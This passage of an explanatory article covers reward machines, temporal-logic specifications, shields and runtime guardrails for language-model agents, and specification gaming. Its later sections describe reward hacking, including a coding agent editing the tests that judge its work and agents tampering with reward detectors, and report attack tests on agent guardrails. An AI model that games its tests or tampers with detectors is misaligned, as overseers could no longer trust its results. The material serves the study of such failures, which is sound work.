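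Asking about single events nevertheless worked much better than asking the same model whether the whole task was done. Agents rewarded according to the model's judgement of the whole task completed the three-triangle sequence in 14% of episodes, compared with 100% for agents with a reward machine. For putting a cube in the drawer and opening the window, the completion rates were 0% and 73%. Part of the difficulty is memory. When Parac and Ardon asked the model to estimate progress on "reach a triangle, then a circle" from shuffled images, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the true order. Splitting the episode at the triangle and judging each half separately raised the correlation to 0.99.

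### Machines written by a foundation model

*ARM-FM*, from Université de Montréal and the Mila institute, automates the other piece of handwork. It uses foundation models, which are large pretrained models that can do many tasks, to produce the machine and its detectors:

1. A generator model receives the task in English and a picture of the environment, and writes the states, transitions and rewards.
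2. A critic model checks the draft. Its instructions cover missing events, penalties for lost progress, and rewards that an agent could hack. The two models repeat this for several rounds, and a person can take the critic's place.
3. The models write and check a short Python function for each event.
4. Each machine state also gets an instruction in English, such as "pick up a blue key". The agent receives a vector that represents its meaning, so it can reuse what it learned about one key when another task involves a similar one.

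For a grid task in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, GPT-4o wrote this machine:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no key | has key | u₁ | 0.2 |
| u₁, has key | door is open | u₂ | 0.3 |
| u₁, has key | no longer has key | u₀ | −0.2 |
| u₂, door is open | at the goal | u₃ | 1.0 |

The detector for "has key" reads the simulator's memory to check what the agent is carrying. The method programs detectors automatically, but it still needs a simulator that exposes such facts, and a robot in a real kitchen has no equivalent variable to read.

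On three hard grid tasks with several doors, keys or obstacles, a deep Q-network with a generated machine reached near-perfect reward, while the same network without one learned nothing, even with a bonus for exploring. A language model acting directly as the agent also failed. In Craftium, a three-dimensional world like Minecraft, an agent with a machine learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. In a third environment, one agent learned ten tasks at once, and another, trained on two tasks, could carry out a new one made of familiar steps. The results are averages of three runs. The agents without machines received a task reward only for finishing, as in the paper's robot-arm tests.

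To check quality at a larger scale, the researchers had open models write machines and detectors for 1,000 tasks and used another language model to grade them. Larger models did better, with Qwen3-32B among the best. The grader was also a Qwen3 model, so its grades may have been biased towards other Qwen3 models. No person corrected any of the 1,000 machines.

### How often translation goes wrong

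The Toronto group ran a smaller test in which people judged the results. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o and o3, a later OpenAI model, English descriptions of the four GeoGrid tasks and asked for a reward machine five times per task. All of o3's machines were correct. GPT-4o's were all correct for three tasks, but each of its five machines for the fourth, which was to visit all six objects in colour order, had one wrong transition. That task needs a machine with about 10 states and 18 transitions.

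Parac and Ardon had Gemma 4 choose the propositions as well. In 114 of 120 runs across twelve tasks, its reward machine gave the same rewards as the expert's on every sequence of labels. The other six were malformed, which is the least dangerous kind of error because software can reject malformed machines automatically.

These descriptions were far more precise than everyday instructions. The Toronto prompt for the triangle sequence specified the reward, when to give it and when to end the episode, whereas an instruction like "visit the triangles in order" leaves the model to infer all three.

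Language models score lower when translating more complicated sentences into temporal logic. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 1,475 random LTL formulas, turned them into English by fixed rules, and had three language models paraphrase the results. Models then translated the paraphrases back into LTL, and software checked whether each translation was equivalent to the original formula. Claude Opus 4.7 got 68% right and GPT-5.5 got 63%. With a few worked examples in the prompt, they got 69% and 67%. Accuracy fell with longer formulas and more deeply nested temporal operators, while the length of the English sentence mattered much less.

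Random formulas are probably harder than most real tasks, since few tasks people want done require operators nested nine deep. Some of the errors also came from the English paraphrases. The researchers inspected the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29% of all paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points.

Connecting the logic to a particular environment makes the task even harder. When Bayat and colleagues replaced abstract propositions with coloured regions for a wheeled robot, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate was 48%. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) had already criticised older benchmarks, on which systems scored almost perfectly, for leaving out this step. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o translated only 8% of requirements correctly, or 15% with five examples, while the paper's own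 system reached 28%. GPT-4o mostly failed by writing valid formulas with wrong or invented proposition names. It is an old model by now, but this type of error is still informative, because the examples taught it the format of LTL and very little about which propositions to use.

*LTLGuard* (2026) improved the translations of four small open models by enforcing LTL's grammar and supplying relevant examples. However, a grammatical formula may not mean what the person intended.

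Bayat and colleagues' software automatically constructed a controller for 97% of the correct translations it could handle, and every one of those controllers satisfied its formula. The software would guarantee the wrong behaviour if the translation were wrong.

### Whether a person can catch the errors

The people who most need a translator find it hard to check a formula. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested six models on 15 requirements from real software documents and judged all 450 resulting formulas by hand. They found the models useful as assistants but stressed that it takes expertise to judge whether a valid formula matches the requirement. For example, reversing the arrow in the formula for staying in the shed at night gives "always (at_shelter → is_night)", which lets the agent stay outside all night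 and forbids it from being in the shed by day.

Newcomb and Ochoa had each model explain which phrase of the requirement became which part of the formula. This should help a reader, but a model that misinterprets its own formula may describe the intended meaning instead of the actual one. Bayat and colleagues use a safer method, in which a program with fixed grammatical rules turns the formula back into English and the user approves that sentence before the robot acts. They have not yet measured how many errors users catch this way.

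Reward machines are easier to follow than nested formulas, and people improved some of the machines in *ARM-FM*. One machine had no transition for dropping the key after picking it up, so a person asked for one. In the robot-arm tasks, the rewards led agents to grasp an object but not move it to its goal, so a person rescaled them. The agents' behaviour revealed this second fault, which someone reading the machine could easily have missed.

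The rescaled machine is still flawed because it rewards a loop. It gives a reward of 0.2 when the arm gets near the object and 0.4 when the arm grasps it, then subtracts 0.4 and returns to its first state if the arm lets go. Each round of approaching, grasping and letting go therefore earns 0.2. Completing the task earns 2.9 from the machine, so without discounting, 15 rounds would earn more. *ARM-FM* argues that its machines preserve the optimal policy, assuming that no loop has a positive total reward, and states that all its machines meet this condition. A program could have found the loop by adding up the rewards around every cycle.

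The machine for mining a diamond has a simpler error. Its transitions run from u₀ to u₁ for wood and from u₁ to u₂ for stone, but its list of rewards places stone, iron and diamond on the transition from u₀ to u₁ as well. Read literally, it rewards only wood. The agent learned the whole sequence, so the training code presumably didn't use the printed rewards. The model produced this machine without human intervention, and the researchers singled it out as a notable success.

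Other errors cannot be seen in the machine. In the Toronto translation test, the English description of the task that avoids triangles asks for red, green and blue in that order, but the agents trained on red, blue and green. Even a perfect translation would have reproduced the error. The code that detects an event can also fail to match the event's name. One machine in *ARM-FM* has an event called "entered_goal_room", and its Python function returns true whenever the agent is in the five leftmost columns of the grid. On a map with the goal room elsewhere, the reward would be wrong even though the diagram would look just as sensible.

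## Enforcing temporal rules while an agent runs

An agent may break a rule even when its reward machine and detectors are correct. If the machine subtracts points for a violation, the agent weighs that penalty against the other rewards it can earn. Another approach is to run the rule's automaton alongside the agent and block any action that would lead to a violation. The agent then can't trade a violation for other rewards, but the designer needs a model of what actions lead to.

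### One rule as a penalty and as a block

Suppose a delivery robot must never enter a laboratory (B) before it has visited a disinfection station (A). The direct route takes the robot into B on its third step and to the delivery point on its fifth. The route through A takes 13 steps. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of p for entering B too early lowers the value of the direct route by 0.81p:

| Reward for delivery | Penalty | Value of direct route | Value of route through A | Better for the robot |
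|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.28 | break the rule |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | keep the rule |
| 10 | 0.5 | 6.16 | 2.82 | break the rule |
| 10 | 5 | 2.51 | 2.82 | keep the rule |

The penalty has to be more than about 0.46 times the delivery reward. To calculate this, the designer needs to know the length of both routes, and the minimum penalty rises if somebody later raises the delivery reward. The robot also has to enter B too early, probably many times, to learn about the penalty.

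The rule's automaton is like a reward machine without the rewards. It has three states: before the visit to A, after it, and violation. While the automaton is in the first state, a filter can remove every move into B from the robot's options. The robot then does best by going through A, whatever the size of the delivery reward. It also follows the rule from its first episode.

The filter must check more than one step ahead, though. Suppose the floor beside B is wet, and a robot standing there may slide into B no matter what it does. Stepping onto the wet floor breaks no rule, but afterwards no action is safe. The filter has to block that step, which it can do only if its model includes the slippery floor. If the only way to A crosses the wet floor, the robot will never make its delivery. A designer who could tolerate an occasional slide into B might prefer a penalty to a filter.

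### How a shield finds the safe actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call this kind of filter a shield. In their main example, an agent learns to heat a 100-litre water tank cheaply by opening and closing a valve. The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The safety formula is:

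always (level > 0) ∧ always (level < 100)
∧ always ((open ∧ next close) → (next next close ∧ next next next close))
∧ always ((close ∧ next open) → (next next open ∧ next next next open))

Building the shield takes five steps:

1. Software translates the formula into an automaton, which keeps track of recent valve changes.
2. The designer supplies a second automaton, called the abstraction, which describes how the water level can change. It does not need probabilities or the heater's energy use, which the agent will learn about.
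3. Software combines the two automata into a game, which has 602 states for the tank. On each turn the environment makes any move that the abstraction allows, and the controller chooses an action.
4. Software starts with all the states that are not violations, removes every state from which the environment can force play out of the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. From any state that remains, the controller can avoid violations forever.
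5. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to one of the remaining states.

For the tank, the shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres, so opening it at 94 could bring the level to 100. The shield also stops the agent from closing the valve until the level reaches 4 litres, because the valve must then stay closed for three seconds, and the tank could lose 3 litres in that time.

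Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never violates the formula during or after training, and that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

The guarantee depends on the abstraction covering everything the environment can do. If the tank starts leaking 5 litres per second, it may run dry despite the shield. The game counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the controller, so the proof doesn't cover what happens after that. The shield also needs a correct reading of the water level, just as a reward machine needs correct labels.

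In the shielding experiments, an unshielded simulated car was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. In a 9 by 9 grid world with bombs, a shielded agent and an unshielded agent with ordinary penalties for unsafe actions both reached the maximum reward, but an unshielded agent with large penalties did not. Large penalties can therefore reduce performance, although this evidence comes from only one small environment.

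A shielded agent does not necessarily learn the rule. One type of shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces the unsafe ones. If the agent then attributes the replacement's reward to its own choice, it has no reason to stop choosing unsafe actions. The designer must keep the shield in place after training.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the work of building a model. A single function call generates the model from the code of a simulated grid world, including one where the agent may slip into lava. The designer can also set a threshold for the risk of reaching the lava, instead of forbidding every risky action. A real building has no such code, so its model can't be generated this way.

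### Restraining bolts

The method in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) doesn't need a model because it goes back to using rewards. The name comes from a Star Wars device that restricts what a droid can do. The bolt is a separate program with its own sensors and a list of LTLf formulas, each with a reward. On each step, software adds up the rewards of the formulas satisfied so far, as in the translation of Camacho and colleagues, and the agent receives the total on top of its own reward.

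In one example, a robot serves guests at a party. The bolt requires it to give everyone exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. The bolt detects guests' ages and records what each has had, which the robot cannot do, and sends the robot only the current automaton states. The same bolt can therefore work with different robots, and the robot needs fewer sensors.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent can learn an optimal policy from its own state and the automaton states. Their proof assumes that, given those states, the features available only to the bolt do not affect what happens next. The assumption is plausible at the party because the guests sit in fixed places, so the robot can learn never to serve wine to one seat. If the guests swapped seats between episodes, the robot could not tell which one was the minor.

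A bolt's rewards can also be too small to change what the agent does. In the laboratory example, if the bolt adds a bonus of r on delivery when the robot has visited A first, the route through A is worth 0.28 × (1 + r). The direct route is worth 0.66, so the robot prefers to go through A only if r is more than about 1.32. De Giacomo and colleagues note that the bolt's designer must know roughly how large the agent's own rewards are, but their paper doesn't cover how to choose the scale.

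Their agents learned to clear the bricks in the video game Breakout from left to right, and to serve two guests correctly after about a minute of simulation. Because the researchers chose each experiment's time limit so that the agent would always find a policy that obeyed the rules, these results do not show how often a bolt fails. They say they do not guarantee that an agent will obey the rules, even after training. But a bolt can encourage behavior that no shield can enforce, such as eventually serving every guest, because a shield's safety formula can only rule behavior out.

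### Temporal rules for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model acts mainly by calling tools, such as a program that looks up a customer's order. Some rule violations are visible only in the history of calls. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the rule that an irreversible action on an object requires earlier approval for that same object. Approving a deletion and deleting a file may each be fine alone, but the approval has to be for the file that is deleted. Ordinary LTL would need a separate proposition for every file, so researchers often use logics with variables.

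*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks each tool call before it runs. One of its rules lets the agent look up an order only after identifying the customer by email, and only if the order belongs to that customer. When the model proposes a call, a solver adds it to the record of past calls and checks whether the record can still satisfy every rule. If not, Agent-C has the model generate another call.

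Rules of the form "X only after Y" do not require a game like the water tank's, since the agent can always decline to make a call. Rules about the future, such as a requirement to close a file after opening it, are harder to enforce. Agent-C allows the agent to open the file because it can be closed later, but cannot make the model close it. If the model never does, the session ends with an error, and the guarantee covers only sessions that end without one.

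Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks, and on 17 attacks in each domain, in which a simulated customer asks for something forbidden. The results for two leading models of late 2025, without and with Agent-C, were:

| Model and domain | Tasks with no violation | Tasks completed with no violation | Attacks that caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 29% → 0% |
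| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% | 12% → 0% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 4% → 0% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% | 2% → 0% |

The 100% figures are unsurprising, because the system refuses any call that breaks an encoded rule. The agents also completed slightly more tasks within the rules, which is more informative. The table does not show whether they completed fewer tasks overall, since a task completed by breaking a rule counts as a failure. Checking also took time. With Qwen3-32B, an open model, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds, compared with 333 without restrictions.

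An encoded rule may also be looser than the policy behind it. The retail policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues' condition for this accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name, without checking whose card it is. A refund to a stranger's gift card would satisfy the rule unless the refund tool checks this.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses simpler rules. Each rule names an event, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. For example, before a bank transfer, if the recipient is not a family member, the user must confirm. The rules are not temporal formulas, but a condition can be a program that reads the agent's history.

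In Wang and colleagues' tests with a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories. Without them, the robot completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. Success on safe tasks fell slightly when the rules were used, from 58.6% to 54.3%. Evaluating a rule's conditions took one to three milliseconds, while a typical run lasted 10 to 25 seconds. The team wrote these rules from descriptions of the benchmark's own risks, so the results provide little evidence about unforeseen hazards. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model were sometimes too crude. One banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

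*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses GPT-4o to extract LTL rules from policy documents. Because some extracted rules are wrong, the system gives each rule a learned weight, so other rules can outweigh it. The system then compares acting with not acting, and gives each option a probability proportional to e raised to the total weight of the rules it satisfies. An action that breaks a rule of weight 2 has a probability of 0.12, against 0.88 for not acting, and the system would normally block it. But if not acting would break another rule of weight 3, the action's probability rises to 0.73 and the system may allow it.

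On recorded web tasks, ShieldAgent judged about 91% of cases correctly and raised false alarms in 4.8%. It took just over 30 seconds per case, compared with six or seven for asking GPT-4o directly. When it gave feedback to a working web agent, the share of successful tasks that complied with policy rose from 68% to 81% on a maps site and from 23% to 51% on GitLab, a site for software projects.

Newer results are similar to Agent-C's. *Soteria* (2026) reports no violations in five runs of an updated airline benchmark, where its agent completed 50.8% of tasks within the rules. That rate was clearly better than with no guardrail, but its confidence interval overlapped with AgentSpec's. The monitor added negligible time compared with the language model's response time. The survey *SoK* (2026) points out that basic temporal logic cannot express some useful requirements, such as a limit on the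 rate of false alarms over a rolling period, because it cannot do arithmetic.

The evidence is still limited. The developers of each system ran these tests themselves, mostly on customer-service and web benchmarks. Kamath and colleagues' test sets have only 17 cases each, so one successful attack changes the harm rate by about six percentage points.

There is even less evidence about training language-model agents to follow temporal rules. A reward machine could, for example, reward a refund only if the agent had first identified the customer, but no one seems to have published an experiment that trains a tool-using agent this way. Li and colleagues' reward machine agents at Toronto act in grids and control a simulated robot arm. The group's work on language-model agents, *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, uses LTL to monitor the agents and intervene, not to reward them.

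Training could be useful even with a filter in place, because the model wastes tokens (word fragments) on calls that get blocked. In one version of Agent-C, the model has to write a new call from scratch after each rejection. On the airline tasks, a small open model using this version wrote an average of 899 tokens per run, of which the system discarded 498 because of formatting errors or broken rules.

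## What explicit task structure does and does not do against specification gaming

Filters and penalties enforce only the rules that somebody has written, and specification gaming usually begins with a reward or rule that somebody wrote badly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides cases of gaming into two overlapping groups. In one, the reward itself is flawed, and the remedy is to change what earns reward. In the other, the reward is reasonable but a bug or missing constraint lets the agent bypass the challenge, and the remedy is to repair the environment. A reward machine treats the order of events, the events themselves and the size of rewards separately, so a finer division is more useful here:

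| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong order or repeatable credit | A racing boat earns points by hitting the same target again and again |
| Omission | A delivery robot breaks a vase that its reward does not mention |
| Rule kept only to the letter | An agent that must spend the night in a shelter gets itself killed at dusk |
| Wrong weight | A delivery robot accepts a small penalty for entering a laboratory without disinfecting first |
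| Tampering | A coding agent edits the tests that judge its work |

### Wrong order and repeatable credit

Agents often go round in circles when they can collect the same small reward repeatedly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) mentions examples from several Atari games, including Kangaroo and Bank Heist, and from a boat race on a 3 by 3 grid.

The error arises in a larger, invented race with four targets, A, B, C and D. Hitting a target earns a reward of 1, and the target soon reappears. A full lap takes 40 steps and hits all four targets, so it earns 0.1 per step. A tight circle around A takes 5 steps and hits one target, so it earns 0.2 per step. The designer wanted laps, but circling earns twice as much per step.

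The patrol machine from the office gridworld removes the error. It waits for A, B, C and D in turn and gives a reward of 1 when the boat completes the lap. Over 1,000 steps, the totals are:

| Behaviour | 1 per target | 1 per completed lap | 0.25 per target, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sails laps | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Circles target A | 200 | 0 | 0.25 |

After the first hit on A, only a hit on B advances the machine, so further hits on A earn nothing. Rewarding only complete laps makes rewards rarer, which slows learning. The last column shows that the designer can divide the reward among the four targets without making circling worthwhile again.

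The designer could also fix the problem without a reward machine. If the course is a ring, the reward could be 1 for crossing the finish line forwards and −1 for crossing it backwards. This reward is Markov, and only complete laps add to the total. With either remedy, somebody first has to notice that the boat can gain reward by circling.

The reward machine makes repeatable credit easier to notice, because it appears as a cycle in the diagram, like the grasping loop in the robot-arm machine. But checking for cycles with a positive total reward would not be enough to identify loopholes. The lap machine also has such a cycle, and only the designer knows that sailing laps is the task and the grasping loop is a loophole.

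Some loopholes produce the same labels as the intended behavior, so a reward machine rewards them too. In one of the example tasks from Camacho and colleagues, the agent puts gems in a bag, delivers the full bag to a shed and gets an empty one. If a machine rewards each delivery and gems can be taken back out of the shed, the agent can earn reward forever by delivering the same ones. The labels record a full bag and a visit to the shed, but not which gems are in the bag. Similarly, the boat could cut across the middle of the course and still earn reward, as long as it touched the targets in the right order.

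### Harm outside the vocabulary

A simple reward machine gives the same rewards for any two histories with the same labels. The proof follows from the definition that Toro Icarte and colleagues give, and takes two lines. Suppose both histories have the labels σ₁, σ₂, …, σₙ:

1. Both start in u₀, and each later state is uₜ = δᵤ(uₜ₋₁, σₜ), so the machine goes through the same states in both.
2. The reward on step t is δᵣ(uₜ₋₁, σₜ), so the rewards are the same in both.

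Harm that changes no label therefore does not reduce the agent's reward. If the designer of the coffee machine leaves out the proposition "decoration", two deliveries that take equally long and have the same labels earn the same return, even if the robot breaks a vase during one of them. The robot may even earn more by breaking it. If the route through the vase takes 4 steps and the way round takes 8, then with γ = 0.9 the first earns a return of 0.73 and the second 0.48.

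The proof does not cover general reward machines, whose reward functions can depend on any detail of the environment state and the action. A designer could use one to penalize the robot for stepping on a vase, but the designer would still have to think of vases, and the environment state would have to include their locations. The machine's next state would still depend only on labels, so if no label records the breakage, the machine cannot later withhold the delivery reward because of it.

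A designer might hope that a narrow reward is harmless, since it says nothing about vases either way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show that this is usually wrong. They call a written reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return of the true reward. Suppose the written reward is 1 for a delivery, and the true reward also subtracts 0.6 for a broken vase:

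| Policy | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers half the time, breaks nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always delivers, always breaks the vase | 1.0 | 0.4 |

A written reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may use any stochastic policy, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. This is because a policy's return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the agent takes each action in each state. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some change in the agent's behaviour raises one and lowers the other.

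A reward machine's reward is Markov in the product MDP, whose states pair an environment state with a machine state, so the return is a weighted sum there too. If the designer's true reward is also Markov over those pairs, the theorem applies unchanged.

One advantage of an explicit vocabulary is that it is short enough to check for omissions. The office machine uses only eight propositions, so a colleague can read the list and ask why it includes nothing about vases. Finding the same omission in a neural network that computes a reward from images would require experiments.

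### Rules kept only to the letter

An agent can also satisfy a rule whose propositions are all relevant and correct without doing what the designer wanted. One example is the night rule from Camacho and colleagues, "always (is_night → at_shelter)". The setting is a world where zombies come out at night, so the purpose is presumably to keep the agent safe. Several kinds of behaviour satisfy the formula:

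| Behaviour | Satisfies the formula | Serves the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Works by day and goes to the shed before dusk | yes | yes |
| Stays in the shed day and night | yes | yes, but gets no work done |
| Spends the night in the shed with a zombie | yes | no |
| Gets killed just before dusk, which ends the episode | yes | no |

More formulas can close these gaps. Another of Camacho and colleagues' examples, "always ¬near_zombie", rules out sharing the shed with a zombie. A reward for collecting gems gives the agent a reason to go out by day, and a negative reward for dying discourages it from ending the episode early. Formal languages make such additions easy because software can translate each formula separately and combine the results. A programmer adding the same conditions to a long reward function could more easily break something else.

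The additions depend on somebody foreseeing each gap, though, and some gaps lie in how the program decides whether a proposition is true. Suppose it sets "is_night" to true when the agent's surroundings are dark. An agent carrying a torch would then keep "is_night" false and could stay outside until morning while satisfying a correct formula at every step.

### Wrong weights

The delivery robot that should disinfect before entering the laboratory is an example of this error. When the delivery reward is 1, the robot does best by breaking the rule if the penalty is 0.3 and by following it if the penalty is 0.5.

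The machines for these two penalties have the same states, arrows and vocabulary, and differ only in the size of the penalty. Nothing in the structure shows which size is right. But the diagram puts each number next to the event it belongs to, so a reader can see that the penalty for breaking the rule is less than a third of the reward for a delivery, and can object to it.

One possible remedy is to learn the rewards from demonstrations. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest that a user could define the machine's states and transitions, then use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward function for each state. This division of work makes sense because people can often describe the stages of a task more easily than they can decide how large the penalty for a mistake should be. However, the method would copy the expert's bad habits, as would learning a whole machine from an expert.

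Another remedy is to replace the weight with a limit, such as at most one early entry a month, which is often easier to state. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) tests this general approach in a small world where the written reward deliberately differs from the true one, so that it can measure the effect exactly. A reward machine cannot in general express a limit on an expected total, so the designer would need a constrained learning algorithm as well as the machine.

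Reward shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so it does not help with wrong weights or any other error in this section that makes gaming optimal.

### Tampering with the detectors

The same-labels argument also applies to false labels. If an agent can make the labelling function output {office} when the agent is somewhere else, the machine rewards it as if it had reached the office, because the labels are the same in both cases and are the machine's only input.

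Tampering can increase an agent's reward only when the reward comes from detectors that the agent can influence. The red-light and kitchen agents, for example, learned from true rewards, so they had nothing to gain by fooling their trackers. But if the program that scores a coding agent's work is an ordinary file in its workspace, the agent can raise its score either by improving its code or by editing the scorer.

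A reward machine can include tampering as an event. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents programming tasks in which agents can easily cheat by editing the test files, and a program detects such edits automatically. "Test file edited" could therefore be a proposition that moves the machine from any state to a terminal state that gives no reward. This works only if the agent cannot tamper with the program that detects the edits.

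It is usually simpler to make the files read-only or use a shield that blocks the edit. This fits the distinction in *AI Finds A Way*, which recommends repairing the environment when the agent has found a way out of it. A learned detector can fail without any tampering, because training may lead the agent to situations where the detector makes mistakes, as happened with the end-to-end reward model for the robot arm.

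### The written reward as evidence of intent

The Toronto group did not present reward machines as a solution to specification gaming. In their 2022 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a designer may forget to penalise some undesirable change, and that an agent may find unintended ways to maximise its reward. They write that "reward machines in general do not address this problem", although the machines may make it easier to specify behaviour that extends over time. That benefit matters in the boat race example but not in the vase example.

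In the same passage they cite a 2017 proposal by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, known as inverse reward design. It treats a reward function written by hand only as evidence of what the designer wanted. The agent considers several possible intentions and applies Bayes' rule:

P(intention | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | intention) · P(intention)

Suppose the robot in the vase example starts out thinking it 50% likely that the designer cares about vases. If the designer wrote the reward machine for the coffee task with a vase-free building in mind, the probability stays at 50%, because even a designer who cared about vases would have had no reason to mention them. If the building was full of vases, and a designer who cared would have forgotten to mention them only 10% of the time, the probability falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%.

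If a broken vase would cost the designer 1, the robot's choices are worth:

| Building the designer had in mind | Through the vase | Round the vase |
|---|---|---|
| No vases | 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Many vases | 0.73 − 0.09 = 0.64 | 0.48 |

The robot goes around the vase in the first case and through it in the second. An agent that followed the reward machine literally would go through the vase in both cases.

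This approach handles omissions better than any change to the machine could, because the designer does not have to list every possible harm. The agent must still include vases among the things a designer might care about, and have some idea of which situations the designer considered. The approach is also compatible with reward machines. A machine with explicit stages may even be better evidence than a bare list of rewards, because it shows which events the designer had in mind.

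### What a program can check

The best argument for explicit structure is that people and programs can examine the reward before an agent trains on it. Some checks that work on a finite machine are impossible or unreliable on a neural network, and no program can perform them on all reward code.

The simplest check covers one step at a time. For the coffee task's reward machine, software can check all 512 combinations of machine state and label and list any in which the robot earns a reward while breaking a decoration. The list is empty for the corrected machine, but it would contain 64 combinations if the condition for delivery were just "office", as in the 2018 drawing. The designer would learn about the error even if no robot had ever encountered a vase in an office doorway.

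Rules about sequences need one more step. Software translates the rule into an automaton, runs it alongside the reward machine, and searches every reachable pair of states for a reward that comes after a violation. This is a form of model checking, which engineers have long used on hardware and software. A two-state reward machine and a three-state rule automaton have only six pairs of states, so an exhaustive search takes almost no time. Adding a model of the environment would also show which violations can actually happen.

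A designer can also test a machine on example traces, as programmers test code. Software can even generate the examples. If two people draw machines for the same task, it can compare the machines and print a short sequence of events that they reward differently. For the two readings of "visit A, B, C and D in that order", one such sequence is A, C, B, C, D. The designer then only has to decide whether a robot that passed through C on its way to B should earn the reward.

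This argument rests on automata theory, not on experience with reward machines. The checks are also limited because they only compare one formal statement with another in the same vocabulary. Software can find a reward that comes after a decoration is broken only if "decoration" is a proposition. If the designer never thought of vases, neither the machine nor the rules for checking it will include them.

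### How well people read temporal logic

People also have to write the rules and judge the results, and two studies suggest that they do this much less well than writers on formal methods often assume.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their research after a seminar in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody else pointed it out. They ran four surveys over two years. The first, of 90 students, produced the questions for the others. The shares of wrong answers in the later three were:

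| Participants | English to LTL | LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 47% | 24% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them, and errors in writing are the ones that reach the agent. The most common mistake was leaving out "always". For the night rule, this would give "is_night → at_shelter", which applies only to the first step. An episode that starts in daylight would satisfy it immediately, so the agent could spend every night outside.

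Many people also misread "until". The formula "¬office until coffee" requires the robot to get coffee eventually. But about half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 thought that an "until" formula could hold even if its second part never came true. Someone who reads it that way would think the robot could satisfy the formula by doing nothing.

Some of the errors came from ambiguity in the English sentences rather than faulty logic. Among the 57 students' formulas, 18 correctly expressed a reasonable reading of the sentence, but not the one the researchers intended. The students could also check only the grammar of their formulas, whereas a designer at work could run them on examples.

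Participants seemed to do better when they judged whether a particular trace satisfied a formula. Greenman and colleagues found signs of a misconception in 82 of 728 such answers, or about 11%. This is not quite the same as the share of wrong answers, but it supports showing designers concrete traces as well as formulas.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested something closer to approving a robot's instructions. They used signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and measured quantities to the operators of LTL. Each of 62 participants saw 30 specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. For each specification, participants had to say whether every plan that satisfied it would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

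Participants got 45% right on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. More often than not, participants judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged those that allowed the team to lose. Misjudging the latter is worse for safety because it means approving a specification that permits harm. Participants were also almost as confident when wrong as when right.

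Presenting the formulas as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called formal specifications interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

Other evidence is more favourable. In a study of Z, an older specification language, Bollin and colleagues found that students interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%. Siu and colleagues reply that these students were in a formal methods class and that the highest score was for recognising symbols. They also cite work by Vinter and colleagues, in which trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification referred to real things. Reward machines carry the same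 risk, since readers may assume that a proposition with a familiar name like "at_shelter" means everything they associate with a shelter.

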